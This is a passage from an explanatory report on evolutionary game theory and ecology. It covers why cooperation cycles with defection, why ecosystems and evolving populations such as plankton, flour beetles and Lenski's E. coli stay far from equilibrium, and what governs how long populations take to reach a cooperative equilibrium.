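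Imhof and colleagues also found that the population can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though it keeps cycling, because it leaves the other two stages much faster. This result depends on chance events in a finite population. In an infinite one, a tiny share of tit-for-tat players among defectors would dwindle before they met each other often enough to gain.

Cycles are common in other games too. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) lists studies that found them under several learning rules, including the replicator dynamics and the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gradually shifts towards choices that have done well. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, point out that for a broad class of learning rules, the population's long-run average provably approaches a kind of equilibrium, but the population at any particular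 time may be far from it.

### Why clever strategies don't end the cycle

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that no strategy, even one more sophisticated than tit-for-tat, can hold out against defectors for good if the chance of another round is high enough. In any equilibrium, some neutral newcomer can spread by luck and so give a second newcomer an advantage, which they call an indirect invasion.

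Their 2018 simulations used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, and a 75 per cent chance of another round. Two tit-for-tat players each earn an average of 12 points per encounter, while a defector who meets one earns only 7. But unconditional cooperators also earn 12 with tit-for-tat players and with each other, so their share of the population can drift up or down at random. A defector earns 16 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than five ninths of the population, defectors do better than everybody else and spread.

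A population of defectors can start cooperating in a similar way. A suspicious form of tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it always defects, so it too can spread by luck. If a player then arrives who cooperates in the first two rounds before starting to copy, the suspicious player copies the first cooperative move, and the two cooperate from the second round on. The newcomer earns 9 points from this, while a suspicious player earns only 4 against another suspicious player.

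To see how often this happens, García and van Veelen represented each strategy as a machine that could have any number of states. Every population began with only defectors. Players reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and rare mutations added, removed or altered states. Populations of 512 and 1,024 cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the moves out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

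García and van Veelen conclude that making players smarter won't stop the cycles, because the proof covers every strategy, however sophisticated. They think the way players come up with new strategies matters more for the level of cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) likewise treats the rate at which players try random new strategies as one of the factors that determine whether cooperation evolves.

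The proof depends on neutral newcomers, and mistakes can make them less neutral. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically together until one of them makes a mistake. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) studies games with such mistakes and gives conditions under which a strategy keeps a large basin of attraction against any combination of rivals. That is much better for cooperation than endless cycling. But the paper acknowledges that experiments with people playing repeated games have given its strategy little support.

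*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that if more complicated strategies carry a small payoff penalty, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning the only one that, once everyone uses it, always does better than any small group of newcomers. But when the penalty is small enough, newcomers that do almost as well as the defectors can still lead a population out of full defection.

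### When the payoffs evolve too

All of these models keep the payoffs fixed, but organisms can change how much they invest in working together. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let mutations alter the payoffs as well as the strategies. Each population had 100 players, who played an endlessly repeated game in which a cooperator gave up C and its partner gained B. Each player's choice depended on what both players had done in the previous round. At first C was fixed at 1 and B at 3, so only strategies evolved, and cooperation soon dominated.

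Then Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs change too, assuming that a larger benefit (B) also has a larger cost (C). In their main case, each extra unit of cost brought 1.25 extra units of benefit. Cooperators gained by raising both, because the reward for mutual cooperation, B − C, went up. But this lowered the ratio B/C, which determines how well cooperation resists defectors in the repeated game. Eventually defection took over, even though the potential reward for cooperating kept growing. The population's average payoff often fell as well.

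If the cost rises from 1 to 10, the benefit rises from 3 to 14.25 and the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 4.25. But the payoff from exploiting a cooperator also rises, from 1.5 times that reward to about 3.4 times. In a game that could end after any round, cooperation would then require a 70 per cent chance of meeting again, up from 33 per cent. Each cooperator's investment makes sense on its own, but together these investments make cheating more attractive.

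The collapse depends on this link between cost and benefit. If mutations raised the benefit and left the cost unchanged, cooperation stayed stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, cooperation became more common, even though its payoff fell. Stewart and Plotkin think the harmful link is common in nature. Some marine bacteria, for example, release molecules that capture iron for the whole population. A mutation that improves a cell's machinery for taking the iron back in increases the cell's benefit but also uses more energy. Defectors are common among these bacteria.

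In another version, cooperators could evolve ways to recover part of the benefit they lost when they met a defector. Cooperation still collapsed first, but then the game changed so that cooperating against a defector gave a higher payoff than defecting against one, and most players ended up taking turns to cooperate.

### The share of time spent cooperating

Cooperation often holds when the same partners keep meeting, when reputations are known, or when cooperators mostly deal with each other. Even then, it can fail if defecting is much safer, if new strategies keep arriving, or if cheating becomes more profitable. These results are consistent with the claim that cooperation wins under suitable conditions, but they contradict the claim that competition reliably leads to cooperation.

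In the cycling models, cooperation wins only in the sense that populations spend most of their time cooperating. A population that cooperates for 99 per cent of 100,000 generations still spends 1,000 generations in defection, perhaps in ten spells of 100. A group that can survive only 50 generations of defection would die out in the first spell.

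## Why do ecosystems and evolving populations stay far from equilibrium for so long?

Ecosystems and evolving populations can stay far from equilibrium because the forces moving them are weak, some of their parts change much more slowly than others, or the way out of their present state is hard to find. Their surroundings may also change before they can settle. The cycles of cooperation and defection in the previous section came from models, but ecologists have also recorded long transients in lakes, forests and laboratories.

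### From weeks to a century

Hastings and colleagues collected thirteen kinds of real or modelled example. These are some of them:

| System | What happened | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voles, lemmings and grouse in Europe | Regular cycles stopped, started or changed length | 60 for voles, 20–30 for lemmings, 5 for grouse | About 30 years |
| Flour beetles in a laboratory | Nearly constant numbers gave way to large swings | 15 | 70 weeks |
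| Caribbean coral reefs | Seaweed took over from coral | 20–25 for coral, 50–100 for seaweed | 10 years |
| Dungeness crabs | Large swings slowly died down | 10–15 | 45 years |
| Microbes in a laboratory | The community slowly switched between stable states | 20–40 | 6–12 weeks |
| Shallow Dutch lakes | Clear water with plants turned murky | 1–5 | 1–5 years |
| Many species after habitat loss | Populations gradually died out | 20–100 or more | 1–100 years |

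Ecologists usually measure time in generations, because a period that is short for one species can be long for another. The same 30 years covered 60 generations of voles but only five of grouse. The microbes went through more generations in a few weeks than the crabs did in 45 years.

The last row describes what ecologists call extinction debt. When people clear most of a forest, the remaining patch may be too small to support all its species in the long run, but many of them survive there for decades. Larger areas usually hold more species, so ecologists can estimate the debt by comparing the number of species in a patch today with the number that areas of its size held in the past. The transient is better than the equilibrium here, so a survey soon after the clearing would underestimate the damage. Recovery can lag as well. In some North Carolina streams, the mix of fish and invertebrates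 still reflected the habitat of about 40 years earlier, although the habitat had since improved.

These examples show that long transients happen, but not how common they are, because Hastings and colleagues were looking for them. A few of the transients, such as those in the Dutch lakes, are also short when measured in generations.

### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, all need light and much the same nutrients. In summer those nutrients are scarce, so competition should be severe. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, when several species depend on the same resources in the same place, one of them eventually drives out the rest. Yet tens of species of algae can live together in a small volume of water. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how this was possible.

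Hutchinson's main answer was that the competition never finishes. He compared how long one species would take to replace another under constant conditions with how long the environment takes to change significantly, for example from one season to the next. If replacement is much faster, the better competitor wins before conditions change. He expected this among laboratory animals and perhaps among fast-breeding bacteria. If replacement is much slower, as it is for birds and mammals that live for several years, the contest lasts through many seasons, and the winner must be able to live in all of them. Both kinds of population can approach an equilibrium.

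A population can fail to settle even though it changes quickly, if its environment changes about as quickly. Hutchinson thought this was true of organisms whose generations last days or weeks. Before the best summer competitor can drive out the others, autumn arrives and may favour a different species.

Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this explanation. If conditions keep turning against one species and then another, some should die out by chance during a bad spell. But the mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut shows that the same few kinds of algae were common there together for very long periods. Large numbers may protect them. Hutchinson considered an alga with one cell per litre, which an ordinary survey would hardly detect. It would still have a billion cells in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre. If its births and deaths balanced on average, its risk of random extinction would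 take more than a million years to reach 1 per cent.

Hutchinson also considered explanations that don't need constant change. Some algae release vitamins that others require, and predators can hold back a species that would otherwise take over. He doubted that such effects could support tens of species, especially in the well-mixed open ocean. Later models suggested another possibility, that competition among several species can keep their numbers swinging irregularly forever, even under constant conditions. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a thesis that tested Hutchinson's solutions in two reservoirs, notes that in current theory, differences between species still matter when disturbance is frequent.

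Millidge cited plankton as evidence that fierce competition need not produce uniformity. The mechanisms he described, such as the advantage that rivals gain when one species becomes very common, would preserve diversity at equilibrium. But if Hutchinson was right, the diversity lasts only because the plankton never reach equilibrium, and under constant conditions most of the species would disappear. Plankton would then be a good example of how long competition can take to reach its final outcome, but a poor guide to what that outcome is.

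### Bacteria that keep improving

Some populations keep evolving in a constant environment, so changing conditions can't be the whole explanation. Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski and his successors have kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks. Every day, a researcher moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples, which it can later revive to compete bacteria from different decades in the same flask. The team measures fitness as the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of a reference strain in the same flask.

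For years the bacteria seemed to be approaching a limit. By 2013, as Lenski explained in *No peak in sight for evolving bacteria* (2013), their progress was "slowing down but not really leveling off". Michael Wiser and colleagues had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where *w* is average fitness compared with the original ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

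without a ceiling: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first curve never rises above 1.70, and it gets 90 per cent of the way there by generation 40,000. The second, a power law, also flattens, and more than 60 per cent of its gain over the first 60,000 generations comes in the first 10,000. But it never stops rising, because each doubling of the elapsed time raises fitness by about 7 per cent.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to generation 60,000. It reports more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations; the other three no longer suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. The bacteria gained 5.1 per cent, and all nine populations improved. Both curves were fitted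 to data from before the last 10,000 of those generations. For that stretch alone, they predicted gains of 0.5 and 1.7 per cent, and the bacteria gained 2.7 per cent.

Wiser's team could explain why progress slows without stopping. Helpful mutations often arise in several lineages at once, and since these bacteria don't exchange genes, the lineages compete and most of the mutations are lost. A new mutation also tends to help less in bacteria that are already very fit. In a model with both effects, fitness grows as a power law. The bacteria had not reached a ceiling after 60,000 generations, equivalent to about 1.5 million years for humans, though no experiment can rule out a ceiling far above their present fitness. *Return of the coli*, a post on the LTEE website, reports that the bacteria had passed 82,500 generations by late 2025.

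Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions and found the same long-term rise in fitness whether they measured the advantage per generation or per daily cycle, although the ranking of the twelve populations changed. But higher fitness here means only greater success against rivals. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations growing alone produce fewer, though larger, cells than their ancestors did.

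Other *E. coli* populations have adapted much faster. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria short of nitrogen became 56 per cent fitter in 1,000 generations, while Lenski's populations needed at least 20,000 for a similar gain. In *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations*, six lineages on an unfamiliar food source improved rapidly for about 500 generations, then changed little for the next 500. That may be a real plateau, but 500 generations is too short to detect improvement as slow as that of Lenski's bacteria in recent decades.

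### Slow passage near a saddle

*Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) defines long transients to include both a long stable spell that ends in a sudden switch, as in the flour beetles, and very slow drift throughout, as in Lenski's bacteria. For most of the causes it discusses, the paper gives a scaling law for how the length of the transient depends on some property of the system.

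One cause is a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts a system from some directions and repels it in others. On the uneven surface described earlier, a saddle is a mountain pass. A ball rolling down from the heights on either side slows almost to a halt on the level ground at the pass, then rolls off into a valley.

Close to a saddle, the system's distance from it grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the rate of escape. The time it spends nearby is therefore proportional to 1/λ, so halving the rate doubles the time. It also depends on how close the system comes. To move from a small distance *d* to a larger distance *D* takes

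t = ln(D/d)/λ

The same formula explains the slow populations in the stag hunt. The tipping point at 75 per cent is an unstable equilibrium with an escape rate of 0.75. A population that starts at 75.1 per cent is ten times closer to it than one that starts at 76 per cent, so it should need ln(10)/0.75, or about 3.1, more units of time, which matches the difference between the 10.4 and 7.3 units found earlier. But a stag-hunt population is delayed this way only if it starts near its tipping point, whereas a saddle can draw in systems that start far away.

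In a standard model of predators and prey, enriching the prey's habitat makes both populations swing more widely. With enough enrichment, the cycle passes close to two saddles, one with no animals and the other with no predators and as many prey as the habitat can support. The populations linger near each saddle and move quickly between them. The flour beetles' period of nearly constant numbers probably had a similar cause, since the model that best describes them has a saddle. Only some of the beetle populations went through such a period, although all began with similar numbers.

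Three species can also take turns to dominate, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the simplest model, each spell of dominance is longer than the last by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, a spell ten turns later would be about 1,000 times as long. Biologists have seen this kind of rotation in lizards, bacteria and yeast, though in nature random disturbances stop the spells from growing for ever.

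### When the equilibrium has already gone

A change in conditions can make a valley shallower until it disappears. If the ground where it used to be is still almost flat, a ball there rolls away very slowly. Ecologists call the remains of such an equilibrium a ghost, because the system behaves for a time as if the equilibrium still existed.

In a group of about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands, a period of low water let plants spread across the lake beds and clear the water. When the water rose again, the clear state was no longer stable. Some lakes turned murky at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years.

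Morozov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model of oxygen in the ocean, which researchers developed to study the effects of global warming. Let *c* be the amount of dissolved oxygen and *u* the amount of phytoplankton. With the values they use, the model is

dc/dt = Au/(c + 1) − uc/(c + 1) − c

du/dt = (1.8c/(c + 0.7) − u)u − 0.2u

In the first equation, phytoplankton produce oxygen at a rate that depends on *A* and use some of it themselves, and some is lost in other ways. In the second, phytoplankton grow faster when there is more oxygen, crowd each other, and die.

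When *A* is 1.9, the model settles at a healthy level of oxygen. Solving the equations shows that this equilibrium disappears when *A* falls below about 1.384. Morozov and colleagues set *A* to 1.38, 0.3 per cent below the tipping point. Oxygen drops for about 20 units of time and then levels off. From about time 30 to time 300, it stays within 10 per cent of the level at which the equilibrium vanished. Then it falls quickly to zero, and the phytoplankton die out.

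Oxygen measurements taken between times 50 and 250 would have given little reason to worry. The environment doesn't change just before the collapse, so a search for a recent cause would fail. The collapse happened because *A* had crossed the tipping point earlier, and it would have happened however slowly *A* had fallen, although fast change can also be dangerous in itself.

The time a system spends near a ghost follows a power law in its distance past the tipping point, and in the standard case is proportional to one over the square root of that distance. A system a quarter as far past the tipping point stays near the ghost twice as long, so systems that have only just passed it appear stable the longest.

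The delay leaves time to act, but adding phytoplankton would only postpone the collapse, because there is no longer a healthy equilibrium for them to return to. Raising *A* above the tipping point would restore that equilibrium, but if the oxygen had already fallen too far, the system would still be in the basin of extinction. In that case, people would have to restore both the conditions and the population.

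### A winner that seems to be losing

Transients also last long when some parts of a system change much faster than others. Phytoplankton can grow 10 to 30 times faster than the tiny animals that eat them. Spruce budworms breed every year, but the fir trees they feed on need much longer to regrow their foliage. Budworms can therefore stay rare for decades and then multiply suddenly once the foliage has recovered.

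The fast part of such a system can settle before the whole system does. In the budworm's case, the number of insects adjusts to the current state of the trees within a few years, then keeps adjusting as the trees slowly change. If ε is the speed of the slow part divided by the speed of the fast part, the length of the transient is proportional to 1/ε.

A model of two competing species shows how misleading this can be. Morozov and colleagues write it as

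du₁/dt = r₁u₁(1 − b₁u₁ − a₁u₂)

du₂/dt = r₂u₂(1 − a₂u₁ − b₂u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates. The *b* terms measure how much each species limits itself, and the *a* terms measure how much its rival limits it. With the chosen values, the only stable outcome is that species 2 survives and species 1 dies out.

In the model, species 2 changes 500 times faster than species 1. Species 1 starts out so numerous that species 2 can't replace its losses and almost vanishes within the first twenty units of time. Species 1 is also too numerous to keep up its own numbers, but it declines so slowly that it hardly seems to change, so at that point it looks like the winner. If a few members of species 2 survive until species 1 has thinned out, species 2 recovers and takes over.

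The growth rates do not affect where this competition ends. They are outside the brackets, so they change how fast each population grows or shrinks but not the size at which it settles. If both species had the same growth rate, species 2 would still win, but without the long period in which it seems doomed. So someone could correctly predict the winner and still know little about how the competition will unfold.

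### Chaos and chance

The populations in some systems fluctuate chaotically, with no calm period that could be mistaken for equilibrium. They follow fixed rules but never repeat, and tiny differences in the starting point soon grow large. Chaos can also be transient, as when a food chain fluctuates this way for hundreds of generations and then settles into a regular cycle or dies out.

Such transients can be extremely long because the way out is narrow and the system finds it only by accident. Suppose a change in conditions has opened a small exit from the region in which the system wanders. To get through, the system must stay close to the exit for *T* steps in a row. In a chaotic system the chance of this is roughly e^(−λT), where λ is now the rate at which nearby paths separate. The closer the system is to the tipping point where the exit first opened, the larger *T* is. If *d* is the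 distance past that point, the average wait is proportional to

exp(k/d^γ)

where *k* and γ are positive constants that differ between systems. This grows much faster than the waiting time near a ghost. If both constants are 1, reducing *d* from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the wait about 22,000 times longer.

A system's size can also keep it far from equilibrium for a long time. In models with many neighbouring habitats, the length of a chaotic transient may grow exponentially with the number of habitats. Some of these transients fade gradually, but others end abruptly and without warning because their average behaviour stays the same until then. Large systems are also slow simply because change takes time to cross them. A species that spreads at a steady speed *v* takes time *L*/*v* to cross a habitat of length *L*.

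Random events can end a transient or create one. If a system has two stable states, a rare series of random events can push it from one to the other, as mistakes do in the 20-player stag hunt. The group needs five simultaneous mistakes to leave stag hunting, so halving the chance of a mistake makes the average wait about 32 times longer. It needs sixteen to leave hare hunting, so the same change makes that wait about 65,000 times longer.

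In other cases, random events keep a population from settling at an equilibrium that does exist. Dungeness crab numbers in eight ports on the west coast of the United States swung widely for 45 years. Models fitted to the catches suggest that the population was always returning toward a stable level, but that new disturbances kept pushing it away.

The causes differ greatly in how sensitive they are:

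| Cause | Length of the transient is proportional to | If the small quantity halves, the transient becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle | 1/λ, where λ is the rate of escape | 2 times longer |
| Ghost | 1/√d in the standard case, where *d* is the distance past the tipping point | 1.4 times longer |
| Fast and slow parts | 1/ε, where ε is the ratio of their speeds | 2 times longer |
| Chaos with a narrow exit | exp(k/d^γ) | About 22,000 times longer in the example above |
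| Mistakes in the stag hunt | 1/m⁵ for leaving stag hunting, where *m* is the chance of a mistake | 32 times longer |

### How strong is the evidence?

The mathematics of these transients is much firmer than the evidence about which of them occur in nature. Ecologists seldom have long records, and those they have are full of random variation. To decide whether a population is in a transient, they often fit a model to its history and study the model. This is how researchers explained the crabs and predicted the extinction debt of British butterflies. If the model leaves out something important, the conclusion may be wrong. Hastings and colleagues say the cause of the long transients in laboratory communities with dozens of microbe species is still unclear. They also warn that existing methods for spotting a transient can miss a coming shift or raise a harmful false alarm.

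Researchers can also mistake a transient for equilibrium if they measure only part of a population. During the flour beetles' transient, the number of adults was already swinging while the numbers of larvae and pupae stayed constant, so a team that counted only larvae would have thought the population had settled.

Some systems settle quickly. In simple models without space, a long transient requires some quantity to be small, such as the rate of escape from a saddle or the distance past a tipping point. Otherwise, the system usually reaches equilibrium quickly. Some of the Dutch lakes turned murky as soon as the water rose, and Hutchinson expected competitive exclusion to go to completion among laboratory animals.

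## What determines how long a population takes to reach a cooperative equilibrium?

How long a population takes to reach a cooperative equilibrium depends mainly on how many players have to change strategy at the same time, which depends on who interacts with whom. In a model with 50 players, changing only who interacts with whom cuts the average wait from about ten trillion periods to a few dozen. The kinds of mistakes players make, the new strategies they try and the strength of selection also affect the wait. Fast enough selection can also change which equilibrium the population reaches.

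### Waiting for twenty mistakes

Suppose 50 players choose between Trigger and always defecting in Skyrms's repeated game, and all start as defectors. With a 71 per cent chance of another round, Trigger does better once more than 40 per cent of a player's partners use it. Each period, every player adopts the strategy that does better against the current mix, but has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the other by mistake.

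If everyone meets everyone, 20 players must switch to Trigger by mistake in the same period. If only 19 do, they all go back to defecting. The chance of 20 mistakes in one period is

C(50, 20) × 0.05²⁰ × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

where C(50, 20), the number of ways to pick 20 players out of 50, is about 47 trillion. The average wait is therefore about 10¹³ periods. At one period a second, that would be roughly 300,000 years.

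In general, if it takes *k* simultaneous mistakes to leave an equilibrium and each has probability ε, the wait grows roughly as ε^(−k) as mistakes become rarer. This rule gives only the rate of growth. Here ε^(−20) is about 10²⁶, but the actual wait is much shorter because many different groups of 20 players could make the mistakes. When everyone meets everyone, *k* rises with population size. With 100 players, it takes 40 mistakes, and the average wait is about 10²⁵ periods.

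When the same 50 players are placed on a ring, each meets only the two players next to them. A player with one Trigger neighbour and one defecting neighbour expects 4.75 points per encounter from Trigger and 4.5 from defecting, so one Trigger neighbour is enough to make Trigger the better choice. If two adjacent players switch to Trigger by mistake in the same period, each has a reason to keep playing it, and the players on either side join them in the next period. Such a pair appears somewhere on the ring about once every nine periods. The group of Trigger players then grows by two each period, so it covers the ring in about 24 more periods.

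Cooperation on the ring is also hard to undo. Any two adjacent Trigger players can make it spread again, so at least 25 players, one in each neighbouring pair, would have to defect by mistake at once to end it.

### Who meets whom

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet, history largely determines how people play, because the long-run equilibrium takes too long to arrive. He thought it more reasonable to expect evolutionary forces to decide the outcome when people deal with a few neighbours.

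*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) gives the general formulas. If everyone meets everyone, the wait is of order ε^(−(N−1)q), where *N* is the number of players, *q* is the threshold share, and (N−1)q is rounded up. If each player on a ring meets *k* neighbours on each side, the wait is of order ε^(−k), regardless of population size. In this version, players sometimes skip a chance to revise, so with one neighbour on each side a single mistake can be enough.

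Both formulas describe the wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the cooperative one only if the threshold is below one half. The threshold in the earlier stag hunt was 75 per cent, so one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make a hunter switch to hare. On a ring, two adjacent mistakes would spread hare hunting through the whole population, so dealing with neighbours would bring the worse equilibrium sooner.

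Freedom to move can help in such cases. Weidenholzer describes models in which players choose a location as well as a strategy. Players who want the better equilibrium leave places where others play safe, and those places empty out. But if some players can't move, they may remain stuck in the worse equilibrium while others reach the better one.

*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) extended the analysis to other networks. In one example, players sit on a square grid and switch when at least two of their four neighbours have switched. A rectangular block of switchers can't grow by itself, because each player outside it has at most one neighbour in it. But if a player beside the block switches by mistake, the next player along that side now has two switched neighbours, so the whole side can switch one after another. Mistakes can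 also shrink the block, but once it exceeds a certain size it usually grows.

When mistakes are very rare, they found, the wait is approximately

e^(2βΓ)

where β measures how reliably players choose the better-paying option and Γ is a barrier that depends on the network. To find Γ, imagine players switching one at a time in the easiest order. At each stage, count the links between those who have switched and those who haven't, and subtract an allowance for how strongly the payoffs favour switching. The barrier is the highest value along the way, for whichever part of the network is hardest to convert. On the ring, a growing stretch never has more than two links to the rest. If all 50 players deal with each other, there are 600 such links once 20 have switched.

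| Network | How the barrier changes as the number of players *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Players deal only with others within a fixed distance | It stays below a fixed limit |
| A grid with some extra random links, mostly short | It grows at least as fast as log *n*/log log *n* |
| A grid with extra random links, many of them long | It grows in proportion to *n*, if the payoffs favour switching only weakly |
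| Each player has *k* partners chosen at random | It grows in proportion to *n*, if one converted partner isn't enough to make a player switch |

The wait grows exponentially with the barrier, so when the barrier grows in proportion to *n*, the wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. A population can take exponentially long to change even if each player has only four random partners, while one whose players have many partners nearby may not take that long. In the second row, the new behaviour spreads through most of the network and then stalls at small, tightly connected groups with few links to anyone else.

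Cooperation spreads differently from disease, which moves fastest through well-connected networks because one infected contact can be enough to catch it. A player who adopts a cooperative strategy usually needs several partners who already use it, so a long-distance link to a single cooperative partner may help less than a tight group in which cooperators mostly meet each other.

### When population size stops mattering

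In the 50-player example, a player is as likely to make a very costly mistake as a nearly harmless one. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, assumed instead that costly mistakes are rarer. Players revise one at a time, each once per period on average. If a share *x* of the population has adopted the new behaviour, a player who revises chooses it with probability

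f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β((2 + α)x − 1)))

Here α is how much better the new behaviour is than the old when both partners use it, so a value of 0.5 means 50 per cent better. The threshold share is 1/(2 + α), or 40 per cent when α is 0.5. When nobody has adopted the new behaviour, the chance of choosing it by mistake is 1/(1 + e^β).

This assumption makes a very large difference. With 50 players, a 40 per cent threshold and a 5 per cent error rate at the start, players in the solved model revise about 42 times each, on average, before half of them have switched, even though everyone still meets everyone. As more players switch, a player loses less by mistakenly adopting the new behaviour, so others choose it more often. Mistakes can also accumulate, because the players don't all correct them at once.

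The size of the population still matters in this case. On average, adoption rises to about 10 per cent and then stalls, and it keeps rising only if chance carries it past about 25 per cent. With 50 players, adoption has to grow from five players to thirteen, which happens fairly soon. With 5,000, it has to grow from about 500 to about 1,260 despite a steady tendency to fall back, and this takes more than 10²⁰ revisions per player on average.

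Kreindler and Young showed that a sharp boundary separates slow from fast change. With a starting error rate of 5 per cent, there is no stalling point if the threshold is below about 36 per cent. Adoption then tends to rise all the way, and the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of players. If the starting error rate is above about 12 per cent, this holds for any threshold below one half. They put typical waits at 20 to 50 periods for a starting error rate of about 5 per cent, similar to those in Ellison's simulations of players who meet only their neighbours.

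In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2012), Kreindler and Young proved a similar result for every finite network in which each player has at least one partner. The wait has a fixed upper limit if the starting error rate is at least 5 per cent and the new behaviour is more than 83 per cent better than the old (a threshold of about 35 per cent). At that error rate, a behaviour three times as good as the old one takes at most 55 revisions per player, on average, to reach half the population. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and people reconsider once a week and choose the better option nine times out of ten at the start. The model predicts wide adoption in under seven months.

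In that result, "half the population" is weighted so that players with more links count for more. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, point out that the central player in a star-shaped network alone counts as half. They found a limit that applies to an ordinary head count, even when links keep changing. It requires r(x) > x·r(1) for every share *x* below one, where r(x) is the chance that a player adopts the new behaviour when a share *x* of that player's partners already have. If the gain is too small or the players too consistent, the condition fails and adoption can stay low for a very long time.

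These limits are consistent with Montanari and Saberi's slow networks. Montanari and Saberi let the error rate shrink towards zero, which makes waits very long on every network, and compared how those waits grow. Kreindler and Young kept the error rate at 5 per cent or more. Which result is the better guide depends on how often people or machines depart from the action with the highest current payoff.

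Mistakes help a population move to a new behaviour only up to a point. *The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (Young 2010) counts a behaviour as established once at least a given share of players have adopted it and will very probably keep it, for instance 99 per cent of them with 99 per cent probability. If players make too many mistakes, the population never meets this standard, and if they make too few, the behaviour takes exponentially long to get started. AIs that almost always chose the option with the highest payoff could therefore be slower than people to leave a bad equilibrium, even if they made each choice much faster.

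People may also experiment less when they are content. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players, who all interact with one another, and a 40 per cent threshold. It takes 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave it. But if players in the other equilibrium are happier and make mistakes with probability ε² instead of ε, those 40 mistakes are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones. Because 80 is more than 60, the population then spends most of its time in the other equilibrium instead.

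### Change in small steps

A population can evolve much faster if it can pass through a series of intermediate steady states, as Ellison (2000) showed in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*. Weidenholzer recounts Ellison's illustration of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. If each mutation has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any generation, and the creature with the flap can't survive, the change takes about a million generations because both mutations must appear together. It takes only about 2,000 generations if the creature with the flap can survive.

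Ellison's method adds up the mistakes needed along the whole route. For each resting place on the route, it then subtracts the smallest number of mistakes needed to leave in any direction, including backwards. If the resulting total is *k*, the wait is at most of order ε^(−k).

A change that needs 20 mistakes might have resting places after 5, 10 and 15. If leaving each one takes five mistakes in either direction, the corrected total is 20 − 15 = 5. If one mistake is enough to fall back from each, the total is 20 − 3 = 17. With an error rate ε of 5 per cent, ε^(−5) is about 3 million and ε^(−17) is about 10²². Partial agreements would therefore speed up the move to cooperation a great deal if they lasted, but hardly at all if one defection could end them.

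A new strategy can also shorten the transition even if it is never worth using. In an example by Kim and Wong that Weidenholzer describes, players choose between a safe strategy and one that is better for everyone if all adopt it. With 101 players who all meet each other, it takes 60 mistakes to move from the safe strategy to the better one. The example then adds a third strategy that is always worse for whoever uses it, but harms players of the safe strategy twice as much as it harms the others. If the harm is large enough, one player trying the third strategy gives everyone else a reason to adopt the better one, so one mistake can be enough instead of 60. On a ring where each player meets two neighbours, the harm stays local and the safe strategy recovers.

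### Selection strength, numbers and new variants

Stronger selection makes a population settle faster once it is on the right side of a tipping point, but it also makes a bad equilibrium harder to leave. In the replicator equation, doubling every payoff halves the time needed, so the population that starts with 76 per cent stag hunters takes about 3.7 time units instead of 7.3. In Montanari and Saberi's formula, β represents the strength of selection, and doubling it squares the wait to leave the bad equilibrium. In Kreindler and Young's model, doubling β reduces a starting error rate of 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

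The size of a population also works in both directions. Suppose a new variant reproduces slightly faster than its rivals even when it is rare. In a standard approximation from population genetics, with *N* individuals, a mutation rate *u* and a small advantage *s*, the average wait for a variant that will eventually take over is

1/(2sNu)

The factor 2*s* is the probability that a new variant survives its first generations, when most are lost by chance. A surviving variant then takes about (2/*s*) ln *N* generations to spread through the population. If *s* is 1 per cent and *u* is one in a million, a successful variant takes about 5,000 generations to appear in a population of 10,000 and about 1,800 more to spread. In a population of a million, it takes only about 50 generations to appear, but about 2,800 to spread.

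Large populations therefore quickly find improvements that benefit the first individuals to adopt them. A lone cooperator among defectors seldom benefits from cooperating. When cooperation is beneficial only after a fixed share of the population cooperates, adding players lengthens the wait, but small groups can reach that share on their own.

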